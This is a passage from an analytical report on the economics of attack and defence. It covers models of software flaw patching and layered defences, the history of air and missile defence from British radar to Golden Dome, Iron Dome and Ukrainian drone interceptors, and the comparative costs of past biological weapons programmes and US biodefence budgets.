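In the example, the number of flaws never rises above 100, but real software changes all the time, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender who keeps testing a fixed attack surface will eventually fix every flaw, provided that each remaining flaw has some minimum chance of discovery, every repair works and no later update undoes it. With 100 flaws and a 5 per cent chance of finding each one in each round of testing, the defender has at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing within about 150 rounds. With 1,000 flaws, the defender needs fewer than 200 rounds for the same chance.

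If the attack surface keeps growing, as when a language model accepts longer and longer inputs, the defender still deals with each attack eventually, but there may always be another it hasn't dealt with yet.

Defenders need far fewer tests when each repair closes a whole family of attacks. Suppose each test turns up one of 100 possible attacks at random. A defender who fixes them one at a time needs 519 tests on average to fix them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a family, the average drops to 29.

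*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers and a defender competing as new flaws keep arriving. Each flaw stays open until the defender discovers it and works through a queue of patches. Meanwhile, the attackers who know about it attract more attackers. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers' numbers grow more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and its spare patching capacity (the patching rate minus the arrival rate of new flaws).

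In the paper's main example, the attackers grow at 0.15, and the defender discovers flaws at 0.25 and has spare capacity of 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. When AI doubles both sides' capabilities, spare capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but the attackers now grow at 0.55, which is faster than the discovery rate, and the average becomes unbounded. Most flaws would still be exploited only a few times, but a small number stay open for a very long time and push the average up without limit.

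This example is a good warning against assuming that equal improvements cancel out, but its result depends heavily on what doubles. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers draw in others, but not the rate at which each attacker uses the flaw and moves on. That nearly quadruples the attackers' net growth. If attackers also use flaws and move on twice as fast, the same formula gives about 7 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. If new flaws also arrive twice as fast, the result is 34 again, because the whole contest then runs at twice the speed. In a second model, where attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, the average stays finite.

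A fix also does nothing until somebody installs it. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the result on scaling has little bearing on organisations that barely invest in security. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication.

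In the example with 100 flaws, suppose the program's users install only half of the fixes, at random. The attacker then has 100x(1 − x/2) usable flaws, which is about 10 at x = 0.1, 38 at 0.5 and 50 at 0.99. The number no longer falls at high x, so better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. It would fall only if users installed more than half of the fixes. An organisation in this position would probably benefit more from spending on installing updates than on finding flaws.

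### Many attempts against many layers

A defender can also respond to scale by adding layers. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a future in which AI makes every attack attempt different, so that a defence that stops one may not stop the next. If a target has n layers, each layer fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through them all is

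1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Ten layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the risk from five attempts at about one in a thousand. If the number of attempts rises a millionfold, to five million, 27 such layers, less than three times as many, keep the risk that low.

That depends on the layers failing independently, and attackers may learn. In Lohn's harder case, a layer that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices. If each layer takes about 20 attempts to break and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, 15 layers keep the chance of any breach by 100,000 attackers below 5 per cent. Doubling the chance of detection cuts the chance of a breach to around one in a hundred million, but halving it to 2.5 per cent makes a breach practically certain. A defender relying on layers therefore needs to know its detection rate quite accurately.

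### When attackers wear the defence down

Unlike the models so far, *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) lets the attacker make the defender's equipment less effective. An attacker who invests in AI gets stronger attacks and also gets better at evading or overloading whatever the defender has installed. The added strength helps against any target, but the improved evasion and overloading help only against targets that have invested in AI defence.

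If the odds are even before anyone invests, the chance of a breach in this model is

q = h / (h + 1 + δd)

where h is the strength of the attack, d is the defender's investment and δ is what each unit of that investment is worth. Both h and δ start at 1 here. As an invented illustration, let the attacker buy a package of AI tools that raises h to 1.5 and halves δ.

| Defender's investment (d) | Chance of breach before | Chance of breach after | Attacker's gain |
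|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17 points |
| 9 | 9% | 21% | 12 points |
| 99 | 1% | 3% | 2 points |

The tools are worth more to the attacker when the defender has invested 1 unit than when it has invested nothing. If the tools only made attacks stronger and left δ unchanged, the gain at d = 1 would be slightly below 10 points, so the rise comes from wearing down the defence. A defender's spending can therefore give the attacker a reason to spend more. This incentive fades once the defence is strong. In Bono's simulations with a moderate rate of wear, the attacker's investment also rises and then falls. With rapid wear, both sides end up spending heavily and continue to do so.

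Even so, the chance of a breach is lower in each row than in the row above, both before and after attackers respond. Extra defence still helps, but less than a trial against today's attackers would suggest. The first unit of defence lowers the risk by 17 percentage points before attackers respond, but by only 10 afterwards.

Bono also considers a defender with many surfaces to watch, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. The *arms race ratio*, R, compares how much the attacker's next unit of investment changes the risk with how much the defender's next unit does. Below 1, the defender's unit does more. At the outset,

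R = αNᵖ / (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1)))

Here α is the potency of the attacker's AI, N is the number of surfaces, and δ₀ is the initial effectiveness of the defender's AI. The term s is the defender's capacity to process warning signals, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a warning on one surface helps on the others. The exponent p (not a probability here) measures how thinly s is spread as the number of surfaces grows, and is 1 in the worst case.

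In that worst case, if R is 0.5 with a single surface, it rises to 5 with ten surfaces and no sharing of warnings. With full sharing, R stays at 0.5 however many surfaces there are. With ten surfaces and γ at 0.5, it is about 0.9. So a defender with too much to cover may gain more by connecting its alarms than by buying better ones. The model doesn't include the cost of connecting them, which might be high in a large organisation with old systems.

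### Finding weaknesses or responding to intrusions

A defender with a limited budget also has to decide what to spend it on. When finding flaws and patching them draw on the same capacity, Cosandal and colleagues' rule is to set the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. With total capacity of 0.7 and new flaws arriving at 0.3, this means 0.2 for discovery and 0.5 for patching. Any other split makes one of them a bottleneck.

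Majumdar and Chavan compare finding weaknesses before an intrusion with repairing the damage after one. Since only the product of the two rates matters for deterrence, the cheapest way to reach a given product is to have the same value of each: discovery capacity times its unit price should equal repair capacity times its unit price. (This counts capacity the defender already has, and holds if it needs to buy some of both.)

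In the worked example, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1. Raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 0.6, and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 1.2. For each unit of time an intrusion lasts, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 8. If a unit of attacking effort costs 0.6, the cheapest way to deter the attacker is to raise the discovery rate to about 3.7 and the repair rate to about 1.8, at a total cost of 2.58. Deterring the attacker through discovery alone costs 3.40.

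The best split between deterrence and repair changes as attacking gets cheaper. When a unit of attacking effort costs 0.25, the defender should buy some of each. Intruders then get in 58 per cent of the time, the same as against the best discovery-only defence, but their expected time inside is 0.25 instead of 0.58. When a unit costs 0.125, deterrence is no longer worth buying, and the defender should put all its extra money into repair. The expected time inside is then 0.30, against 0.79 for a defender who can invest only in discovery, and spending and expected losses total 4.10 instead of 6.57.

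Majumdar and Chavan chose these values as illustrations and did not fit them to records of attacks. The reasoning is sound for harm that builds up while an intruder remains, such as spying on a network or keeping a factory shut, but not for harm that happens at once, such as the theft of a weapon design, which quick repair can't undo.

### What theory can settle

These models are enough to reject the common arguments that nothing will change if AI helps both sides equally and that defence is hopeless if the attacker has a larger budget.

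Counting attacks can't show where a real system is on the curve. In the example with 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable flaws both at x = 0.1 and at x = 0.9, yet a tool that improved both sides' searching would make things worse at 0.1 and better at 0.9. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring x, and one way to do that is to have two teams search the same program separately. If each team finds 40 flaws and 16 are the same, each is probably finding about 40 per cent of the flaws. The estimate will be too high if the teams search in similar ways.

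Theory also cannot show whether both sides will improve together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance in cyberspace as partly a result of choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. For example, defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to assure their quality, a constraint that attackers don't face. If a new tool takes attackers from x = 0.1 to 0.5 while defenders are still testing it, the number of flaws attackers can use rises from 9 to 45.

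## What past air and missile defences achieved

Models can show that spending might help a defender at a disadvantage, but we have to look at real programmes to see whether it has. Air and missile defence has the longest record. Since the 1930s, governments have repeatedly paid for protection against weapons that many people thought were unstoppable. The results range from a famous success to seven decades of disappointment.

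### Bombers and British radar

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view of air defence is Stanley Baldwin's 1932 speech to the British House of Commons, *A Fear for the Future*. Baldwin, a former prime minister, warned that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, and that "the bomber will always get through." The introduction to a later reprint, *The Air Threat*, says Baldwin was right at the time because no effective defence against air attack yet existed.

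The difficulty was mostly coverage. Bombers could cross the coast anywhere, and fighters that took off after someone saw the bombers had little time to climb and find them. The alternative was to patrol the whole coast all day, which would have left most fighters in the wrong place when a raid came.

Radar removed the need for these standing patrols. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, the Air Ministry had asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into a weapon after rumours of a German death ray, but he turned to detecting aircraft instead. The result was Chain Home, a line of radar stations along the coast. The Treasury approved the first 20 radar sets for £380,000, which Warfare History Network puts at $28 million in today's money. To save time, the builders used technology already on sale. Watson-Watt's principle was to give the military the third-best system, since the second-best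 would come too late and the best would never come. Five stations were working by August 1938.

The £380,000 did not cover the fighters, telephone lines, control rooms or staff, so the whole defence cost far more. Those parts mattered as much as the radar. The radar stations faced out to sea, and volunteers with binoculars tracked the raids once they were over land. Staff in control rooms combined the reports on a plotting table, and controllers then directed fighters to the raid by radio.

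Before the war, Britain's air force thought it was doing well if its fighters found 30 to 50 per cent of incoming raids. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, they found about 90 per cent, according to MiGFlug's *The Radar Net That Won the Battle of Britain*. MiGFlug sells flights in fighter jets, so these figures are only a rough guide. If they are roughly right, the same number of fighters could meet around twice as many raids. This would be a fall in k, the attacker's advantage per unit in the contest function, and Britain achieved it for much less than a second fighter force would have cost.

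Even when the defenders detected a raid, bombers kept getting through, above all at night, and German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941. In that sense Baldwin was right. But Germany did not win control of the air by day, and it gave up its plan to invade. A defence can succeed even if most bombers reach their targets, because the attacker needs the same aircraft and crews again the next day. After ten raids, a force that loses 2 per cent of its bombers on each raid still has 82 per cent of them, while a force that loses 10 per cent each time has 35 per cent.

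The defence did little to deter Germany, partly because Britain kept it secret. According to Hansard's *air defence*, part of the official record of Parliament, an MP asked Baldwin in 1936 whether better defences had disproved the 1932 statement. Baldwin replied that Britain had made valuable progress, but that revealing the details would not be in the public interest. Secrecy was also useful. The German air force bombed the radar stations at first, but its commander, Hermann Göring, did not understand their importance and soon turned to other targets.

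### Ballistic missiles and Nitze's test

Nuclear missiles revived the old pessimism about defence. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles that critics called Star Wars. His arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, set conditions for building it in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. As Arms Control Wonk (2010) summarises them, a defence had to be feasible, survivable (able to withstand an attack on the defence itself) and "cost-effective at the margin". Time magazine explained at the time that the cost condition meant adding defences must be cheaper than adding offensive weapons.

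Nitze's condition sets a very high standard for marginal improvements in defence. Each additional dollar spent on defence must raise the attacker's cost of success by more than a dollar. If it raises that cost by only ten cents, a rival can cancel the new defence for a tenth of its price and has a strong incentive to do so.

People disagreed from the start about whether missile defence could compete with countermeasures on cost. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cited a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 per cent as much as the shield, and argued that this figure was far too low. It also noted that costs change with technology. One of the main costs has since fallen, as private companies now launch satellites far more cheaply than anyone could in 1985.

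Golden Dome, the current American programme, is therefore a good case for the test. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 to protect the country from missiles of every kind. Its most expensive element would be interceptors in orbit that hit a missile during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. But satellites in low orbit can't stay above one place, so nearly all the interceptors would be somewhere else when a missile took off. In this respect they resemble the standing patrols that radar made unnecessary.

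*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) calculates how many interceptors are needed to have one in range of each missile in a group launched together. The figures below are for an interceptor that reaches 4 kilometres per second and is fired 30 seconds after the missiles are launched. The last column shows the total cost of the interceptors divided by the number of missiles in the group.

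| Missiles to stop | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Initial cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles | 5,646 | $24 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 110 Chinese missiles in one silo field | 27,319 | $118 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles in one silo field | 2,646 | $11 billion | $0.3 billion |

The North Korean row is based on a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, which North Korea may not be able to build yet. Lair and colleagues included it to show how much burn time matters. The Sarmat row is the cheapest because that missile burns for about 245 seconds and then takes time to release its warheads, so each interceptor can reach it from further away.

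To pass Nitze's test, countering one more missile would have to cost the defender less than adding it to the same group costs the attacker. A missile that cost $6 billion, or even $1 billion, would be extraordinarily expensive. Defence against the Sarmat comes closest to passing, but these prices favour the defender because they assume that an interceptor costs $1.3 million before launch, the lowest estimate, and never misses. About a fifth of the satellites would also need replacing every year.

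The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the space layer would have 7,800 interceptors at an average of $22 million each and would cost $743 billion in all. It could engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each, which comes to about $74 billion per missile. Launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost, so cheaper rockets would no longer reduce it much. CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have.

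The government's own figure is much lower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, put its cost at $185 billion over ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings. The two figures also cover different aims. In September 2026 Guetlein said the first stage, due by 2028, would mainly use existing systems to defend against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state. Newer technologies would follow by 2035.

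Guetlein has also told Congress that the space interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. Without them, CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). Affordability is an easier test than Nitze's, since a country may be able to afford a defence that its enemy can offset for much less. Funding is also in doubt, because Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion Golden Dome request in a draft bill in November 2026 (Lawrence, 2026).

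Failing Nitze's test would matter less against a poor opponent. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. If one more missile costs North Korea $50 million, which is only a guess, countering it from orbit over 20 years would cost the United States about 600 times as much on Lair and colleagues' figures and about 1,500 times as much on CBO's. The United States could perhaps sustain the lower cost for a few missiles, at great expense, but not the higher one.

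### Decoys and the cost of one miss

The existing American defence instead fires interceptors from the ground at warheads as they coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This allows more time and takes far fewer interceptors, but the attacker can counter it cheaply with decoys. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air in space to slow it down. The atmosphere strips the decoys away only in the last ten seconds or so before the explosion. If a missile releases one warhead and nine decoys that look just like it, the defender has to fire at all ten.

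The physicists' study considered only a North Korean attack with one missile or ten. It concluded that American defences have a low capability even against these attacks and probably still will in 15 years. It estimated spending on missile defence since 1957 at more than $400 billion in 2020 dollars. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), by two of the study's chairs, updates the figure to more than $500 billion in 2025 dollars. It adds that no system has yet been shown capable of intercepting even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. No one has ever launched such an attack, so the evidence comes from tests and physics rather than combat.

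The programme may fail even if it aims to stop only small attacks. Lamb and Grego cite estimates that a limited strike by Russia or China, meant to coerce the United States, might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. An unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine might involve 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. Either attack would exceed the ten missiles that CBO's space layer could engage at once.

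A high success rate would also be worth less against nuclear warheads than against bombers. If ten warheads are heading for ten cities and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is still a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The American Physical Society concludes that such a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect. This is right if the aim is to make nuclear attack harmless. But losing one city on average instead of ten would be an enormous gain if the defence worked that well and the attacker did not respond by sending more warheads. The Society accepts that a limited defence might have other uses, such as deterrence, but its study does not examine them.

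Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects to the central place of Nitze's test in the American debate, because a budget planner, a force planner and an engineer would each judge a defence by a different standard. A simpler objection is that the test compares the cost of a defence with the cost of an attack and leaves out the value of what the defence protects.

### When an expensive interceptor is worth firing

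Israel's Iron Dome shows how much that omission matters. The system entered service in 2011 to stop short-range rockets, many of them home-made, from Gaza. Critics thought the rockets were too cheap and their flights too short for a defence to make sense. On price alone they had a point, since published estimates usually put an interceptor at about $50,000, sometimes more, and a simple rocket at a few hundred dollars. Israel and the United States have still spent billions of dollars on the system.

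The decision to fire depends on a different comparison. If an interceptor costs c and stops a rocket with probability q, and the rocket would otherwise do harm worth H on average, firing is worthwhile when

qH > c

The formula doesn't include the price of the rocket. With c at $50,000 and q at 85 per cent, the defender gains whenever the expected harm is above about $59,000. For a government willing to spend $5 million to save a life, a rocket with a 1.2 per cent chance of killing one person has an expected harm of $60,000, before counting damage to buildings.

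Iron Dome also saves money because its radar works out where each rocket will land, and the crew does not fire at those heading for open ground. The American Physical Society reports claims that the system disables 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, or 40 to 45 per cent of those launched. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* cites the same record as a limited success. The two percentages imply that the system engages about half of the rockets launched. If it is right that the other half will land on open ground, the 80 to 90 per cent figure is the better measure of protection.

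Suppose a group fires 100 rockets that cost $500 each, and half of them threaten a built-up area. Israel fires 50 interceptors for $2.5 million and stops about 42 rockets. It has spent 50 times as much as the attacker, and so fails Nitze's test badly. But if each of those rockets would have done $200,000 of harm on average, it has avoided about $8.5 million of harm and is $6 million better off. (This ignores the cost of the radars and launchers, which the defender pays whether or not anyone attacks.)

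The gain lasts only while the defender has interceptors left. An attack of the same kind with 100,000 rockets would require 50,000 interceptors, costing $2.5 billion. A rich state could afford them, but its factories might need years to make them. A large enough salvo can also exhaust the launchers near one city within minutes, however many interceptors are stored elsewhere. When interceptors are running short, the defender should save them for the rockets that would do the most harm, so the damage a rocket must threaten to justify firing rises well above $59,000.

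Claimed interception rates can be unreliable. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot batteries tried to protect Israel and American forces from Iraqi Scud missiles, and early reports called them successful. A congressional investigation later found little evidence that they had hit more than a few Scuds. In 2017, a newer Patriot battery fired five interceptors at a missile heading for Riyadh's airport, but the missile's warhead still reached the airport and exploded.

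Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 shows how much the success of a missile defence depends on what the missiles carry. Of about 120 ballistic missiles, half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets but did little damage, largely because air bases are hard to destroy with ordinary explosives. The defenders reasonably called this a success, but the same interception rate would have led to catastrophe if even one of those ten warheads had been nuclear.

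### Cheap interceptors for cheap drones

Ukraine could not copy Israel's approach, because Russia is richer than Ukraine. Russia sends large numbers of Shahed-type drones, slow propeller-driven aircraft of Iranian design that fly into a target and explode. Estimates of their price vary widely, but $35,000 is common. A modern Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Firing one at a drone may make sense if the drone is about to hit a power station, but no country could do it thousands of times a month, and Ukraine needs its few Patriots for ballistic missiles.

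Ukrainian companies responded with small, fast drones that chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. Well-known models cost about $2,500 in 2025. That year Ukrainian commanders put the success rate of interceptor drones at around 70 per cent, and by early 2026 they credited interceptors with most of the Shahed-type drones brought down around Kyiv. These are one side's wartime claims, and the success rate depends on which flights the commanders count.

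Shooting down drones with these interceptors is still cost-effective even if the claims of success are much too high. The table shows the average cost of the interceptors used for each drone destroyed.

| Interceptor | Success rate | Cost per drone destroyed | Compared with a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 drone | 70% | $3,600 | one tenth |
| $2,500 drone | 25% | $10,000 | under a third |
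| $4 million missile | 90% | $4.4 million | 127 times |

Interceptor drones cost less per kill than their targets if they succeed more than about 7 per cent of the time. Counting only the price of the weapons, this defence passes Nitze's test, unlike Iron Dome and the space interceptors. The full cost is higher because crews need training and radar to find targets. Bad weather and faster, jet-powered attack drones also make interception harder.

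A favourable price per kill still doesn't make a country safe. Through much of 2025, Ukraine's air force reported stopping roughly 80 to 90 per cent of attacking drones by all methods, including guns and electronic jamming. In several months that year, Russia launched more than 5,000 drones. If the defence stops 85 per cent of 5,000 drones, 750 get through, and that number rises to 1,500 if the attacker launches twice as many and the success rate stays the same. Cheap interceptors can make it affordable for the defender to expand, but the defender still has to expand about as fast as the attacker.

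### Why the results differ so much

The number of weapons a defender can tolerate getting through explains more of the difference than any other factor. A defence that stops 85 per cent of what it engages is very valuable against rockets with a few kilograms of explosive, useful against attack drones, and nowhere near enough to make a nuclear attack bearable. The first question in judging a defensive programme is therefore how much damage one weapon would do if it got through, and the interception rate comes second.

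Whether an interceptor must cost less than its target depends on how rich the defender is relative to the attacker. Israel can pay 50 times as much for an interceptor as its attackers pay for a rocket because it is much richer than they are, and because the lives and buildings it protects are worth more than the interceptors. Ukraine did not have that advantage and had to find an interceptor cheaper than its target. Nitze's test is therefore reasonable for a defender whose rival has a similar or larger budget, as was true of the United States and the Soviet Union, but too strict for a rich defender with a poor attacker.

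In each of the more successful cases, the defender also found a way to stop wasting effort. Radar removed the need for standing patrols, Iron Dome does not fire at rockets that will land in fields, and interceptor drones are used in place of missiles that cost more than a thousand times as much. Space interceptors are wasteful because almost the whole constellation is out of range at any moment. Spending more would add to that waste unless someone finds a cheaper method.

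Decoys do the most harm when the defender can't tell them from real weapons and each shot is expensive. Russia mixes cheap foam and plywood decoys in with its attack drones. Firing a Patriot missile at one is an expensive waste, but an interceptor drone costs Ukraine only $2,500. In space, even light decoys are convincing and interceptors cost millions, so decoys may defeat the defence altogether.

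These four cases are famous and were chosen to illustrate the argument, so they can't show how often a defence that starts behind succeeds. Three of the four achieved something substantial. The record would look much worse if the selection had instead included the Maginot Line, Patriot in 1991, and the costly American missile defences that, according to the American Physical Society, engineers began under political pressure and later abandoned. A fair estimate would need a list of defensive programmes compiled without regard to their outcomes.

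## Spending on biological weapons and on biodefence

Spending by attackers and defenders is harder to compare in biology than in missile defence, because biological weapons programmes have been secret and most of what defenders buy also protects people from natural disease. The surviving figures suggest that defenders usually outspend attackers, but the ratio ranges from even to thousands to one, depending on which spending is counted.

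### What four weapons programmes cost

States ran three of the four programmes below. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran the fourth. The costs are estimates by historians, who rarely say which year's dollars they use, so converting the figures to 2025 dollars with American consumer prices adds further error.

| Programme | Reported cost | Rough cost in 2025 dollars | Average per year |
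|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–1969 | $700 million over 27 years | $6–9 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Soviet Union, until the early 1990s | $35 billion over 60 years | $50–210 billion | $0.8–3.5 billion |
| Iraq, last five years of the programme | more than $80 million | $220 million | $44 million |
| Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s | $10 million over six years | $23 million | $4 million |

The lower Soviet figure applies if the $35 billion is in 2014 dollars, and the higher one if it is in 1975 dollars. The true figure could be outside that range, because the Soviet Union paid its scientists in roubles and set most prices itself.

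The American total looks firmer, but it is hard to reconcile with an archived Wikipedia article, *United States biological weapons program*, which gives the budget as $300 million a year when President Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1969. One year at that rate would be more than two-fifths of the total for all 27 years. The $300 million may include chemical weapons. If it doesn't, the average in the table is probably much too low.

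Staff numbers also indicate the scale of the Soviet effort. Kenneth Alibek was a deputy director of Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian agency that ran much of the programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his account that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons. By his account, Biopreparat employed about 40,000 of them, of whom only about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. About 15,000 others worked in military institutes, and about 10,000 worked in the agriculture ministry on weapons against crops and livestock.

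The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a much lower total of 25,000 to 32,000 people. Part of the gap may come from differences in whom the sources count. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* lists about fifty research and production centres, some of which worked for the programme only part of the time. The weapons researcher Raymond Zilinskas warned that insiders' testimony covers only Biopreparat's side of the programme, and that the larger military side remains unknown to outsiders.

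The dollar totals probably understate the effort, even going by the lower staff numbers. If each employee cost $150,000 a year in the United States today, including buildings and equipment, a staff of 30,000 to 70,000 would cost between $4.5 billion and $10.5 billion a year, about what the United States now spends on biodefence. The $150,000 figure is a guess, and probably low for laboratory work.

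None of the four programmes got much for its money. Soviet work on engineered pathogens, the main focus of the programme's last two decades, seems never to have gone beyond exploration. Aum Shinrikyo failed at every stage. In the United States, according to Furmanski (2015), only the Chemical Corps, which sponsored the programme, showed much enthusiasm for the weapons among the branches of the armed forces. The programmes lacked people with the right practical skills, and secrecy made it hard for their staff to learn from one another. These were usually bigger obstacles than a lack of money.

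### Why nobody knows the price of an attack

Outsiders do not know what any state spends on biological weapons today, because an international treaty has banned them since 1975 and a government that has a programme hides it. The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing the treaty, and concealed the programme's purpose until defectors revealed it. Even complete accounts might not show how much money went to weapons. FAS describes Biopreparat's staff as divided roughly evenly between work on new weapons and work on cures, and an auditor would struggle to tell which of the two a given laboratory was doing.

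Even exact totals for past programmes would not show how much an attack costs, because states paid for factories, stockpiles, means of delivery and decades of failed experiments, whereas a terrorist may need only one success. In 2001, anthrax letters posted to American journalists and senators killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at an Army biodefence laboratory, though some scientists dispute this. If so, the attack cost the sender almost nothing, because the government had already paid for the training and equipment. Aum Shinrikyo spent $10 million without getting a biological weapon, which shows only that $10 million was not enough for that group at that time.

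Biotechnology has also become much cheaper since then. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. The historical budgets therefore probably overstate what a capable group would need today, but not by a factor of 100,000, because most laboratory work has not fallen in price nearly as fast and practical skill cannot be bought in the same way.

When attacks become cheaper, budget comparisons look better for the defender, even though more people can afford to attack. If an attack costs $20 million and the defender spends $900 million, the defender outspends the attacker 45 to 1. If new tools cut the cost of the same attack to $2 million, the ratio rises to 450 to 1.

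### American biodefence since 2001

The anthrax letters, sent a week after the September 11 attacks, led to a rapid and lasting increase in American biodefence spending. According to FAS's *Understanding President Bush's FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request*, the government spent between $5 billion and $7 billion a year from fiscal year 2002, which began in October 2001. It also put $3.3 billion into Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs that have little commercial market. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) put the total since 2001 at nearly $50 billion. By 2014, civilian spending alone had reached around $79 billion, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*. That is about $120 billion in 2025 dollars, so the United States may have spent as much on civilian biodefence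 in 14 years as the Soviet Union spent on biological weapons in 60.

The Defense Department received about a fifth of the money up to 2008. Its more recent publicly reported share is smaller. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) counts $1.3 billion for the department in 2022, out of $12.1 billion across the government. The total excludes classified work and emergency money for Covid.

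Later military figures cover only parts of the spending. HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* tracks one budget line, for the advanced development of defences against chemical and biological weapons. That line rose from $141 million in 2014 to $233 million in 2025, an increase of about a fifth after inflation.

The government-wide total depends heavily on judgement, because many programmes serve both biodefence and other purposes, and each department estimated what share of them to count. Using a wider definition, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) puts "health security" spending in 2018 at $14.2 billion, which includes protection against chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. More than half of the following year's request was for programmes that cover several hazards or general preparedness.

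### How much of it is for deliberate attacks

Only a small part of the money is specifically for defending against deliberate attacks. Sell and Watson (2013) sorted the $6.69 billion civilian budget for 2014 by purpose and found that $835 million, or 12 per cent, went to programmes with no purpose other than biodefence. The rest went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as supporting hospitals, disease surveillance and basic science.

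ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) gives a similar, more recent share. ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies. The budget covers the department's spending on *countermeasures*, here meaning vaccines, drugs, tests and the work that supports them. The government treats anthrax, smallpox, botulism and filoviruses (the family that includes Ebola) as possible weapons, and the lines for these add up to $0.9 billion, or 14 per cent, of the $6.7 billion total for 2025.

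| Spending in 2025 | All countermeasures | The four threats |
|---|---|---|
| Research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $2,852 million | $44 million |
| Later development, pandemic influenza and management | $1,323 million | $126 million |
| Project BioShield | $825 million | $390 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $344 million |
| Disease control and drug regulation agencies | $701 million | no separate figure |

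About four-fifths of the money for the four threats goes through Project BioShield and the Strategic National Stockpile, mostly to buy products. For countermeasures as a whole, the share going through these two programs is about a quarter. So the United States mainly researches disease in general and stockpiles against a short list of known weapons.

The 14 per cent is too high because it includes money for Ebola, some of which would be worth spending even without the threat of biological weapons, since outbreaks happen naturally. It is also too low because the four budget lines leave out funding for a factory that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, which would be useful after an attack. The budget has no line for engineered pathogens, so it doesn't show how much the government spends on defending against them.

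A defender can also spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year just to keep its present level of protection, because stockpiles need upkeep and their vaccines and drugs expire. About half of the stockpile's $980 million in 2025 went on upkeep and running costs. According to the budget's table, replacing products that BioShield originally bought would take another $2.8 billion between 2025 and 2029.

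### The cuts Congress refused

For 2026, President Donald Trump's administration asked for much less. The table covers ASPR's two largest programmes, the stockpile and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops countermeasures and runs BioShield. The enacted figures and the 2027 request come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 final | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
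|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, with BioShield and influenza | 2,148 | 1,783 | 2,208 | 1,687 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Both | 3,128 | 2,533 | 3,208 | 2,626 |

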